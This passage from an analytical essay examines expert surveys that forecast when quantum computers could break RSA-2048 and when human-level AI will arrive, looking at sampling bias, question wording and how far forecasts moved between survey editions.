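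In December 2024 Google presented Willow, a chip with 105 physical qubits on which larger error-correcting codes had lower error rates than smaller ones. Its best logical qubit held information more than twice as long as its best physical qubit. According to Ivezic, the experts who answered in 2025 singled this out as a major milestone.

This kind of explanation is more convincing if experts said beforehand what would change their minds, and some of them had. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Mosca and Piani asked which experiment would convincingly show that a CRQC was feasible. Most respondents named some form of error correction. Alexandre Blais of the University of Sherbrooke wanted a working logical qubit at least as good as the physical qubits it was made from. Another expert asked for "error suppression as the code distance increases", meaning fewer errors as the code gets larger, which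 Willow achieved. Others wanted more. Daniel Gottesman of the University of Maryland wanted a full error-corrected computation, whereas Google had shown that it could protect stored information.

Some experts had already reacted to work on error correction a year before the jump. In the 2024 survey, Joe Fitzsimons, who heads Horizon Quantum Computing, saw the field at an inflection point because of recent demonstrations of working error correction.

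The other evidence was theoretical. In May 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that fewer than one million physical qubits could break RSA-2048. The leading estimate from 2019, which he co-wrote, was 20 million. Part of the reduction came from a method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that needs only 1,730 logical qubits.

If the number of usable qubits in the best machines doubled every year, a 20-fold cut in the number needed would bring a CRQC 4.3 years closer. The experts' median date moved by about two years. They may have under-reacted, but there are at least two good reasons to revise the date by less than 4.3 years.

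Part of the cut was foreseeable. KPMG's *Q-Day* (2026) gives the 2012 estimate as about one billion qubits, so the requirement had fallen 50-fold in the seven years to 2019. Extending that trend would have given about 700,000 qubits by 2025, which is roughly what Gidney found. By conservation of expected evidence, an expert who already expected such improvements had little reason to revise their forecast, and far less than one who had assumed the requirement would stay at 20 million.

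Designs that need fewer qubits also take longer to run. Gidney's 2019 design would take eight hours, but his 2025 design would take up to a week, and the survey asks about a machine that does the job within 24 hours. A British study of quantum threats to the energy system, by NESO, found that an earlier version of the method by Chevignard and colleagues needed about 3.5 times fewer qubits than the leading design but ran roughly 40 times longer. An attacker who wants to read an old diplomatic cable may be happy to wait a week, so the threat can come closer without a matching change in the correct answer to the survey's question.

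### Results published after the survey closed

The 2025 report came out in March 2026, and new estimates made it outdated almost immediately. The Pinnacle Architecture design would need fewer than 100,000 physical qubits to break RSA-2048 under aggressive assumptions. Google and the start-up Oratomic published estimates for elliptic-curve cryptography, another common form of encryption, which protects much internet traffic and most cryptocurrencies. In *Two Clocks*, Arqit, which sells encryption, gives Oratomic's figure for one standard elliptic-curve key as 26,000 physical qubits, but advises caution because Oratomic has withheld important details. Ivezic calls the Oratomic result a demonstration, though it is a calculation about a machine that nobody has built.

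ITPro's *Google just revised its Q-Day timeline* reports Google's warning that a quantum computer could break current encryption as early as 2029. Shaw's *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* concludes that the field's long focus on RSA-2048 now looks "materially misguided", because elliptic-curve encryption will be broken much earlier. The survey covers only RSA-2048. Keeping the question fixed makes the editions comparable, but a bank that relies on elliptic curves and plans by the survey's figures may leave itself too little time.

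Ivezic argues that these many results show opinion to be a lagging indicator. He would rather track measurable quantities such as the number of logical qubits, how many operations a machine can perform before it fails, and its speed. He has an interest here too, since he promotes his own benchmark and date calculator based on these measures. Still, he is right that a published estimate can be checked and updated at once, whereas survey averages are published months after the experts answered.

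Resource estimates can't replace the survey, however, because they give the size of the machine needed but not the date it will be built. Willow has 105 qubits, so reaching one million takes about 13 doublings and reaching 100,000 takes about ten. If the number doubles every year after Willow, the larger machine arrives in early 2038 and the smaller one in late 2034. If it doubles every two years, they arrive in 2051 and 2044. Changing the assumed growth rate moves the date by 10 to 13 years, while cutting the required qubits tenfold moves it by three to seven. The growth rate depends on money, manufacturing and obstacles that nobody has met yet, so somebody has to judge it, and the survey collects such judgements from people who build the machines.

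The survey also covers topics where there is little to measure, such as secret research by governments or companies, which published estimates exclude by definition. In 2025, most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

The next edition will show whether the new results have changed the experts' minds, provided that readers compare it with the right baseline. "Within ten years" will then mean by 2036, and the 2025 answers already imply about a 33–53% chance of a CRQC by that year, or a percentage point or two less if none appears in the meantime. A ten-year figure in that range would be the highest in the series even though the experts had not changed their minds.

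## Predictions of human-level AI before 2016

The quantum survey has asked the same question every year since 2019, often of the same people. Human-level AI had no comparable survey before 2016, only about a dozen polls, each with its own wording and audience, and a collection of dates that individuals had published since the 1950s. Many readers still concluded from this record that AI is always predicted to be about 20 years away, and that the forecasts are therefore worthless.

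### The early polls

The oldest known poll dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results in 1973, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, says in *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether he ran the poll. A forum post by Stuart Armstrong, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the 63 answers on when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50 and 26 chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

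The answer options were so broad that the median is imprecise. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that people who had 35 years in mind may have rounded up to 50. If "50 years" covered 20 to 50 years and the answers were spread evenly over that range, the median would be about 2014. Even so, only 17 of the 63 respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, which doesn't fit early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism.

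The next polls came more than 30 years later. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, polled attendees using handheld devices. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of people at a 2009 conference on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the attempt to build machines with the full range of human abilities. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll at a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* covers four groups that Müller and Bostrom polled in 2012 and 2013.

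| Poll | Who answered | Milestone | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, published by Michie | 63 computer scientists in or near AI | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
| 2006, AI@50 | 123 conference attendees | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | after 2056 | over 50 |
| 2009, Baum and colleagues | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
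| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 people at a machine intelligence conference | Replacing humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012, Müller and Bostrom | 43 people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Doing most human professions as well as a typical human | 2048 | 36 |
| 2012, same poll | 72 people from AGI conferences | Same | 2040 | 28 |
| 2013, same poll | 26 members of the Greek AI association | Same | 2050 | 37 |
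| 2013, same poll | 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors | Same | 2050 | 37 |

The audiences for these surveys had little in common, so the rows do not form a single series. Read as one, they would show the expected date moving much later by 2006, then at least 16 years earlier in 2009 and ten years later in 2011. Most of those at AI@50 did not work on AGI, according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), and 41% of them answered "never". By contrast, people who attend AGI conferences have mostly chosen to work on the problem. *AI Timeline Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives two reasons to expect early dates from them: optimists are more likely to join such a project, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

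In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel put similar questions to AGI researchers and to other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2031 for the AGI researchers and 2062 for the others. This 31-year gap is three times the largest difference between the table's forecasts since 2009.

The mix of groups also affected the most quoted result of the period. Müller and Bostrom report an overall median of 2040, although three of their four groups gave 2048 or 2050, because 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences. (The list of polls kept by AI Impacts gives 2040 for the most cited authors as well, but that is the figure for all four groups together.)

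Differences in definitions make surveys as hard to compare as differences in audiences do. Baum and colleagues asked about several milestones in 2009, and the median dates were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize. In 2012 people from AGI conferences gave 2040 for doing most human professions. That is ten years later than the 2009 date for the school exam, the same as the date for the Turing test and five years earlier than the date for Nobel-level research, so whether this community had become more hopeful depends on which milestone one treats as equivalent. The Turing test also had no fixed meaning. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that when respondents asked, the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might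 get through five minutes.

Sceptics may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, all predicting earlier dates than their group's average. They found no sign that non-respondents expected AI later, but the other 25 still had not answered.

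### Ninety-five published dates

The other main source was a database of published predictions. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included an estimate of when AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these predictions in *How We're Predicting AI*.

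Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given for a 50% chance, or the median of a group of experts. If a prediction gave a date only for weaker or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. Some of these choices had large effects. AI Impacts points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. Each survey also counted as one entry, so the 1972 survey of 63 computer scientists had the same weight as one journalist's prediction.

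The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and that expertise did not make AI dates more accurate. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh again judged expert dates unreliable in a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

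### The spreadsheet error

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for how the person had reached the date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, which seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without explaining it, or that a non-expert relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore went into the "non-expert" group.

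Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was labeled a "non-expert", and the journalist Brad Darrach an "expert". In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake and credited the open data with revealing it.

Grace published a new breakdown by Armstrong that sorts people by what they worked on. The last column of the next table gives the median of the years by which people said or implied that AI was more likely than not. That column comes from AI Impacts, which had cut the database from 95 entries to 65 by removing surveys, duplicates and other unsuitable items.

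| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

So the groups differ by decades. The table doesn't show who was right, and the percentages imply only eight to 22 predictions in each group. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". Among AI researchers outside AGI, however, about six predictions fell in that range and about five were for dates more than 75 years away. After the correction, the disagreement is still wide, and the argument that experts in this field get almost no feedback to learn from still holds.

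### Predicting AI before one's own death

The error did not affect the test of another popular idea. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) proposed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just inside the predictor's own lifetime. People might predict AI within their lifetimes because it could save them from dying. Kelly named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law after the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had both noticed something like it.

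Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Nine or ten would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after it. A 70-year-old who wants to live to see AI has to predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old does, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

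These results count against the idea that people choose dates to fit their own deaths. Most predictions may still fall within the predictor's lifetime, but we learn little from that, because a 40-year-old who expects AI in 25 years fits the pattern whatever their reasons.

### Does "always 20 years away" make a forecast worthless?

The predicted wait was only roughly constant. In the cleaned database, AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its wait, and predictions from before and after 2000 looked much alike. Most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so this is weak evidence about the long run. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. In the 1972 poll, however, the median wait was longer than in most later polls.

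Suppose, though, that the distance had stayed at 20 years throughout. That would not prove the forecasts inaccurate, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out, because a forecaster who assumes a constant 3.4% chance each year that AI will arrive, if it hasn't already, will always put the median 20 years away. On that assumption, 60 years without AI had a one in eight chance, which is unlucky but hardly enough to discredit the forecaster.

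The defence assumes that forecasters were sure of the hazard, and few people in 1955 can have been. For anyone unsure, each decade without AI should have moved the median further away. By Gott's rule, the median for an effort begun in 1955 would have been 60 years away in 2015. People who still said 20 years had either seen encouraging evidence, such as faster computers, or ignored the time that had passed, and we can't tell which from the distance alone.

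Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the 15 that had already failed, because the failed predictions had given waits much like those in the whole database. AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are not a fair sample of old ones, because predictions with short waits fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, two from 1990 and one from 2000. The failed predictions have an average wait of under 17 years, although the average in each year was 20. So if the failures match the whole collection, the newer predictions must differ from the old ones, which undermines the inference from one to the other. The 15 errors are also not independent, because all the predictions concern the arrival of human-level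 AI, and every date before that arrival is bound to fail.

Selection bias is a more serious problem with published dates. People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 2150. MIRI acknowledged that its database probably had this bias. AI Impacts compared seven polls with public statements by similar people. Three polls gave dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, three gave similar dates, and one gave a date two years earlier. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the resulting error in median estimates at less than a decade.

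This bias can also keep the predicted distance to AI constant. Suppose that only researchers who expect AI within 30 years publish a date, and that their share of the field grows from a tenth to a half. The typical published wait could stay at 20 years while the field's median date moved decades closer. The change would show up in the number of predictions instead of their dates. Growing pessimism can also go unrecorded. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) found that few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from earlier over-optimism. As with the AI topics that Japan's committees dropped, experts who lost confidence fell silent, leaving few later dates to record.

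The people who did publish forecasts were not a broad sample either. About 70% of the individual forecasts that Open Philanthropy collected came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or the people Kruel interviewed.

### What a reader could know in 2015

A reader in 2015 could fairly conclude that specialists who were willing to name a date mostly gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050. In the same polls, they gave it a 10% chance of arriving by some point in the 2020s, so early arrival was not a fringe idea. A reader who looked up how experts compared with other people would have found only the mistaken result, because the correction did not appear until May 2016.

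No poll had put the same question to a comparable group twice, so the record couldn't show whether expectations were rising or falling. The polls also gave little indication of what should change those expectations. Sandberg and Bostrom asked which milestone would mean that human-level AI was at most five years away, and the answers ranged from mouse-level intelligence to winning an Oxford Union debate. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 48% thought cognitive science would contribute most, or among the most, and 40% named neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems. Respondents' choice of method had no clear relation to the dates they predicted, so they may not have based those dates on a detailed view of how the technology would develop. Respondents in 2009 thought that even $100 billion of extra funding would bring AI only a few years closer, and some expected it to slow research down.

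There was equally little evidence of forecasting skill. A month before IBM's Watson computer played the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents gave it a median 64.5% chance of winning. Watson won, but a single success at those odds is almost no evidence that the respondents could predict a date 40 years away.

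## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2023

In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at everything. They asked researchers almost the same questions again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so their results can show whether expectations were rising or falling, which the scattered polls before 2016 could not.

### Who answered

The organisers select people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 those venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people answered, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 they added three conferences and a journal and tried to reach every author. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the email addresses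 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question.

Such low response rates would bias the results if people who expect AI soon were more likely to reply. To guard against this, the organisers described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part ($50 each in 2023), according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace and colleagues also looked up public details of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, but citation counts made no significant difference to the dates people gave. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Full participation would therefore probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

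The organisers assign respondents at random to one of two questions about human-level AI, one on HLMI and the other on *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but respondents in all three editions below put FAOL decades later.

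| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

All the dates come from the averaged curves, which combine both ways of asking. Other publications give slightly different figures because the organisers changed their code and data cleaning. For example, the organisers first reported 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, and the journal version by Grace and colleagues gives 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 survey.

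### What the passage of time would have done

The 2016 curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and so roughly a 6% or 7% chance of arriving in the six years before the next survey. A forecaster who held that curve and learned nothing new would have moved her median to the curve's 53rd percentile under the percentile rule. The curve rises by about one percentage point a year there, so her new median would have been three or four years later, in 2064 or 2065. The next table shows the same calculation for each pair of surveys.

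| | Earlier median | Median without news | Actual median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 to 2022 | 2061 | about 2065 | 2060 | 5 years earlier |
| HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 | about 2061 | 2047 | 14 years earlier |
| FAOL, 2016 to 2022 | 2138 | about 2142 | 2164 | 22 years later |
| FAOL, 2022 to 2023 | 2164 | about 2165 | 2116 | 49 years earlier |

These baselines are rough because they are based on an assumed smooth curve between the published points. They are probably a little late, since the percentile rule overstates the drift of an average of many people's curves, so the five years in the first row are an upper estimate. The baseline hardly matters for the change between 2022 and 2023, because so little time had passed.

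Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved from 2025 to 2029. This is what one would expect even if they had not become more pessimistic about early arrival. A forecaster who ruled out the first six years of the 2016 curve and learned nothing else would have moved her 10% date to between 2028 and 2030. In the 2023 survey the date moved to 2027, about three years earlier than the baseline for that survey.

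*2022 ai expert survey results*, the organisers' first announcement of the 2022 results, described HLMI as about eight years closer than in 2016, because the forecast wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. A forecaster who had learned nothing would have put HLMI about 43 years away in 2022, so the respondents were at most six years more optimistic.

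### Six eventful years with little movement

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI researchers saw several advances that could have changed their forecasts. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent prose and simple code. Programs that draw pictures from written descriptions were spreading when the 2022 survey opened in June.

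Sampling error could still account for the whole revision in the HLMI date from 2016 to 2022. If the 2016 answers were as scattered as the later ones, the margin of error on that change was roughly seven years either way. The FAOL date moved in the opposite direction, to 22 years later than the baseline, but only 97 people answered that question in 2016, and the margin of error on that change was nearly 40 years. The two surveys are therefore consistent with growing optimism, growing pessimism or no change.

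According to Grace and colleagues, the survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 went to 2,652 people who had published at the same two conferences, and 524 took part. Its median of 2060 was one year earlier than the 2061 that Grace and colleagues give for 2016, and two years later than the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the same 2016 answers, so the date had barely moved. Among the 49 matched respondents, the median moved from 2062 to 2076, about 12 years more than drift explains. This change was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence against a rise in optimism before 2019. If it was real, the same researchers became more pessimistic while language models were improving quickly, and more optimistic newcomers hid the change in the full sample.

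In the newer surveys, dates also moved later for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, and earlier for the other three. Drift alone would move most of the dates later.

### Was the 13-year change more than chance?

Grace and colleagues tested whether HLMI forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who were asked to name years. If forecasts had not changed, a difference as large as the one they found would appear about one time in 10,000. After they trimmed extreme answers, the average predicted time until a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4).

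The 2022 sample could still, by chance, have given a date three or four years too late. If the true 2022 date was 2057, the two revisions, measured against their baselines, were about eight and 11 years instead of five and 14. The contrast between a small revision over six years and a large one over the next year would be weaker, but most of the one-year change would remain.

The new venues do not explain the change either. Among the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and where Grace and colleagues checked, their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. A different regional mix also could not have produced the change. In all three editions, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. But the gap between the Asian-educated and everyone else was 11 years in 2023, so even going from no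 Asian-educated respondents to only Asian-educated respondents would have moved the date by only about 11 years. A more realistic rise of 20 percentage points in their share would move it by about two years.

The share of respondents who finished the survey also differed, at 73% in 2022 and 95% in 2023. This could have affected the comparison if, say, sceptics were more likely to give up in 2022. However, about 62% of all respondents gave a valid answer on HLMI in each year, which suggests that few dropouts left before reaching that question.

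Respondents also gave similar answers to questions that the year's events had little bearing on. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI. If the organisers had reached a very different group of researchers in 2023, some of these answers would probably have shifted too.

Following the same people from one survey to the next would be a stronger check. Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers had taken an earlier edition, so matched respondents exist, but the published revisions compare full samples. Not all researchers who published in 2022 were active in 2021, and newcomers who joined the field because recent results excited them might have expected HLMI sooner.

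### Which other forecasts moved

If language models caused the change, forecast dates for language tasks should have moved earlier by more than dates for unrelated tasks. The appendix to the preprint by Grace and colleagues can be used to check this, because it lists the change in the average wait for each task and occupation. The averages again cover only people asked for years, with extreme answers trimmed. About 1.2 years passed between the surveys, so a date stayed the same only if the wait shrank by that much.

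| Milestone | Wait shorter by (years) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Automating the job of AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Automating the job of surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Automating the job of truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Writing a *New York Times* bestseller | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answering questions with no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Folding laundry as well as a shop employee | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
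| Proving theorems fit for a top journal | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Working out the physics of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, seven had significantly shorter predicted waits in the second, and none had significantly longer ones. By chance alone, fewer than one task on average would have had a significantly shorter wait. Five of the seven involve language or speech, and the other two are reconstructing a scene from video and beating the fastest human runners with a two-legged robot. On average, waits shrank by 2.7 years for the 11 tasks based on language or speech and by 0.8 years for the seven based on games. Allowing for the time between the surveys, the predicted dates barely moved for games but came about a year and a half closer for language, a difference that a general change of mood would not explain.

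The average one-year shift for the narrower tasks is easier to compare with the 13-year shift for HLMI if both are expressed as proportions of the forecast wait. If a task was forecast to be seven years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it was less than five years away at the next survey, so the wait had fallen by about a third. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or 37%. The comparison is not exact, because the time that passed between surveys accounts for more of the fall for a near task, but the shifts are much closer in proportion than in years.

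The more distant tasks fit less well. In 2023, only two of the 32 were still forecast to be more than ten years away, proving publishable theorems (22 years) and working out the physics of a virtual world (12 years), and neither had come closer. If the wait for theorems had fallen by 37%, as it did for HLMI, it would have dropped by about eight years, just outside the margin in the table. HLMI also requires machines to outperform people at proving theorems, so the respondents who moved HLMI so much closer were probably not adding up changes in its parts, or at least not in this one.

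The 2023 dates for whole tasks and for HLMI were inconsistent in another way. Respondents expected a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to be solved in 27 years, three years after the forecast date for machines being better than people at everything. Different people answered the two questions, and the averages need not agree exactly, but the mismatch suggests that a difference of a few years between these dates means little.

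### What the researchers had seen

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude also came out before the 2023 survey opened in October. In the same months, two widely signed letters warned of AI's dangers and governments began to discuss regulation. Grace and colleagues list these events but did not test which ones changed the forecasts. Respondents could have reacted to the systems, to the publicity or to one another.

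The larger shifts in forecasts for language tasks suggest that researchers were responding to new AI systems. GPT-4 was much more capable than anything the public could use in mid-2022, and a specialist who saw it answer open-ended questions had good reason to forecast an earlier date for that task. The unchanged date for truck drivers is also consistent with this explanation, because chatbots provided no new evidence about driving.

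The timing fits less well. GPT-3 had been available for two years when researchers answered the 2022 survey, and many of them knew how quickly such models improved with more data and computing power. ChatGPT should therefore have surprised them less than it surprised the public. Yet over the six years to 2022, their HLMI date moved by at most five years relative to the baseline, and it then moved by 14 years in little more than one. If the evidence had accumulated more steadily than that, they under-reacted before 2022 and caught up afterwards, as Nordhaus's forecasters tended to do. They may instead have overreacted to a famous product. We would expect further revisions to earlier dates if they had under-reacted, and a partial return to later dates if they had overreacted.

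Respondents did not report a comparable jump in the speed of their own research areas. The organisers asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of each person's time in an area. In 2016, 67% chose the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. That time was typically about five years, so one remarkable year may not change the answer much. Still, if researchers had forecast HLMI sooner because their own work was suddenly going faster, the share would probably have risen more.

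### How much optimism 13 years represents

A small change in probability can move the median date a lot if the curve is flat. Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 curve for HLMI by the organisers' method and found that it reached 50% in 2047 but did not reach 80% until 2110. On that curve, the chance of HLMI by 2060 is about 60%, compared with 50% in the 2022 survey. The same revision is therefore 13 years in the median date or roughly ten percentage points in the probability by 2060.

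The curve for FAOL is even flatter. In Adamczewski's calculation it reached 50% in 2110, six years earlier than in the organisers' own, and 80% in 2843. Between those dates, each additional percentage point takes 24 years on average. The forecast chance of FAOL by 2164 may therefore have risen only from 50% to about 55% between the two surveys, even though the median date moved by 48 years. That is probably a smaller change in probability than the one for HLMI, whose median moved by 13 years.

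The flatness comes from disagreement among respondents. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that individuals gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. The average of such answers is close to 50%, although few people hold that view. If a few respondents switch clusters, or the next survey happens to draw a few more people from one of them, the date at which the average crosses 50% can move by decades.

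### Decades of difference without any news

Wording alone changed the date forecast in 2023 more than the previous year of AI progress did. Because the organisers assigned people to questions at random, differences between respondents can't explain the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons for it. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast when four specific jobs would be automated and name one that would be among the last to go, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a "task", or forecast when the machines would be adopted, although both questions ask only about feasibility.

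Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked to name years or give probabilities. Curve fitting did not create the gap between 17 and 34 years in the 2023 answers on HLMI, since a similar gap appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates. There, the median respondent who named years put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put it 40 years away. The difference is larger for FAOL, where people who named years put a 50% chance 70 years away, but those who gave probabilities saw only a 10% chance within 50 years.

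Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. He also takes the median of people's probabilities for each year, whereas the organisers take the mean. This gives a median date of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling accounts for most of the difference from 2047, because his method gives median years very similar to the organisers' when he keeps the two questions apart. Taking medians matters more at the ends of the curve. For example, a minority of very confident respondents raises the mean in the early years, so medians give later dates for low probabilities such as 10%.

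Pooling is reasonable if neither wording is better, but 2073 is then a compromise between two questions that respondents clearly understood differently. His stronger argument is about which date readers see. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for HLMI, one also gave the later date for FAOL, and 13 gave neither.

### When a bias cancels

These differences are larger than the revision, but they don't necessarily discredit it. A wording that leads everyone to give a date ten years later has the same effect in both surveys, so it doesn't change the revision.

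A bias that multiplies the wait also multiplies the revision in years, but it leaves the direction and percentage of the revision unchanged. If researchers really moved HLMI from 20 years away to 15, a wording that doubled every wait would produce a drop from 40 to 30, a revision of ten years instead of five. The gap between HLMI and FAOL seems to have been of this type between 2022 and 2023. The wait for FAOL was 3.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2022 and 3.9 times as long in 2023. The forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier and the forecast for HLMI only 13, but the waits fell by similar percentages, 35% for FAOL and 37% for HLMI. That agreement between two randomly assigned groups is good evidence that the change was not a quirk of one question.

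In 2016, the forecast wait for full automation of labor (FAOL) was only 2.7 times the wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). By 2022, the wait for HLMI had shortened by 16%, while the wait for FAOL had lengthened by 16%. The small samples may explain this divergence. Otherwise, the effect of the question wording changed between surveys, and subtracting a fixed number of years or dividing by a fixed ratio can't remove it.

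A bias also fails to cancel if the organisers change the mix of questions. In both surveys, they gave equal weight to people who named years and people who gave probabilities. If they had kept the mixed result for 2022 but used only the answers in years for 2023, the date would have moved 20 years earlier, from 2060 to 2040. If they had used only the answers in probabilities for 2023, it would have moved three years earlier, to 2057. Researchers' beliefs would have been the same in both cases. Even the smaller revision is towards an earlier date, as the published one was, so the way of asking could not have produced the whole change.

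It is harder to rule out that respondents interpreted the same words differently. In 2022, "unaided machines" that do "every task" may have suggested robots as well as software. After a year of chatbots, more people may have pictured a computer program and overlooked physical tasks such as plumbing. Their HLMI date would then have moved earlier even if they expected machines to master plumbing no sooner than before. The unchanged dates for folding laundry and driving trucks are compatible with this explanation. However, the FAOL date also moved earlier, and that question brings physical work to mind because it asks about occupations, which counts against this explanation as the main cause.

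### The 2024 edition

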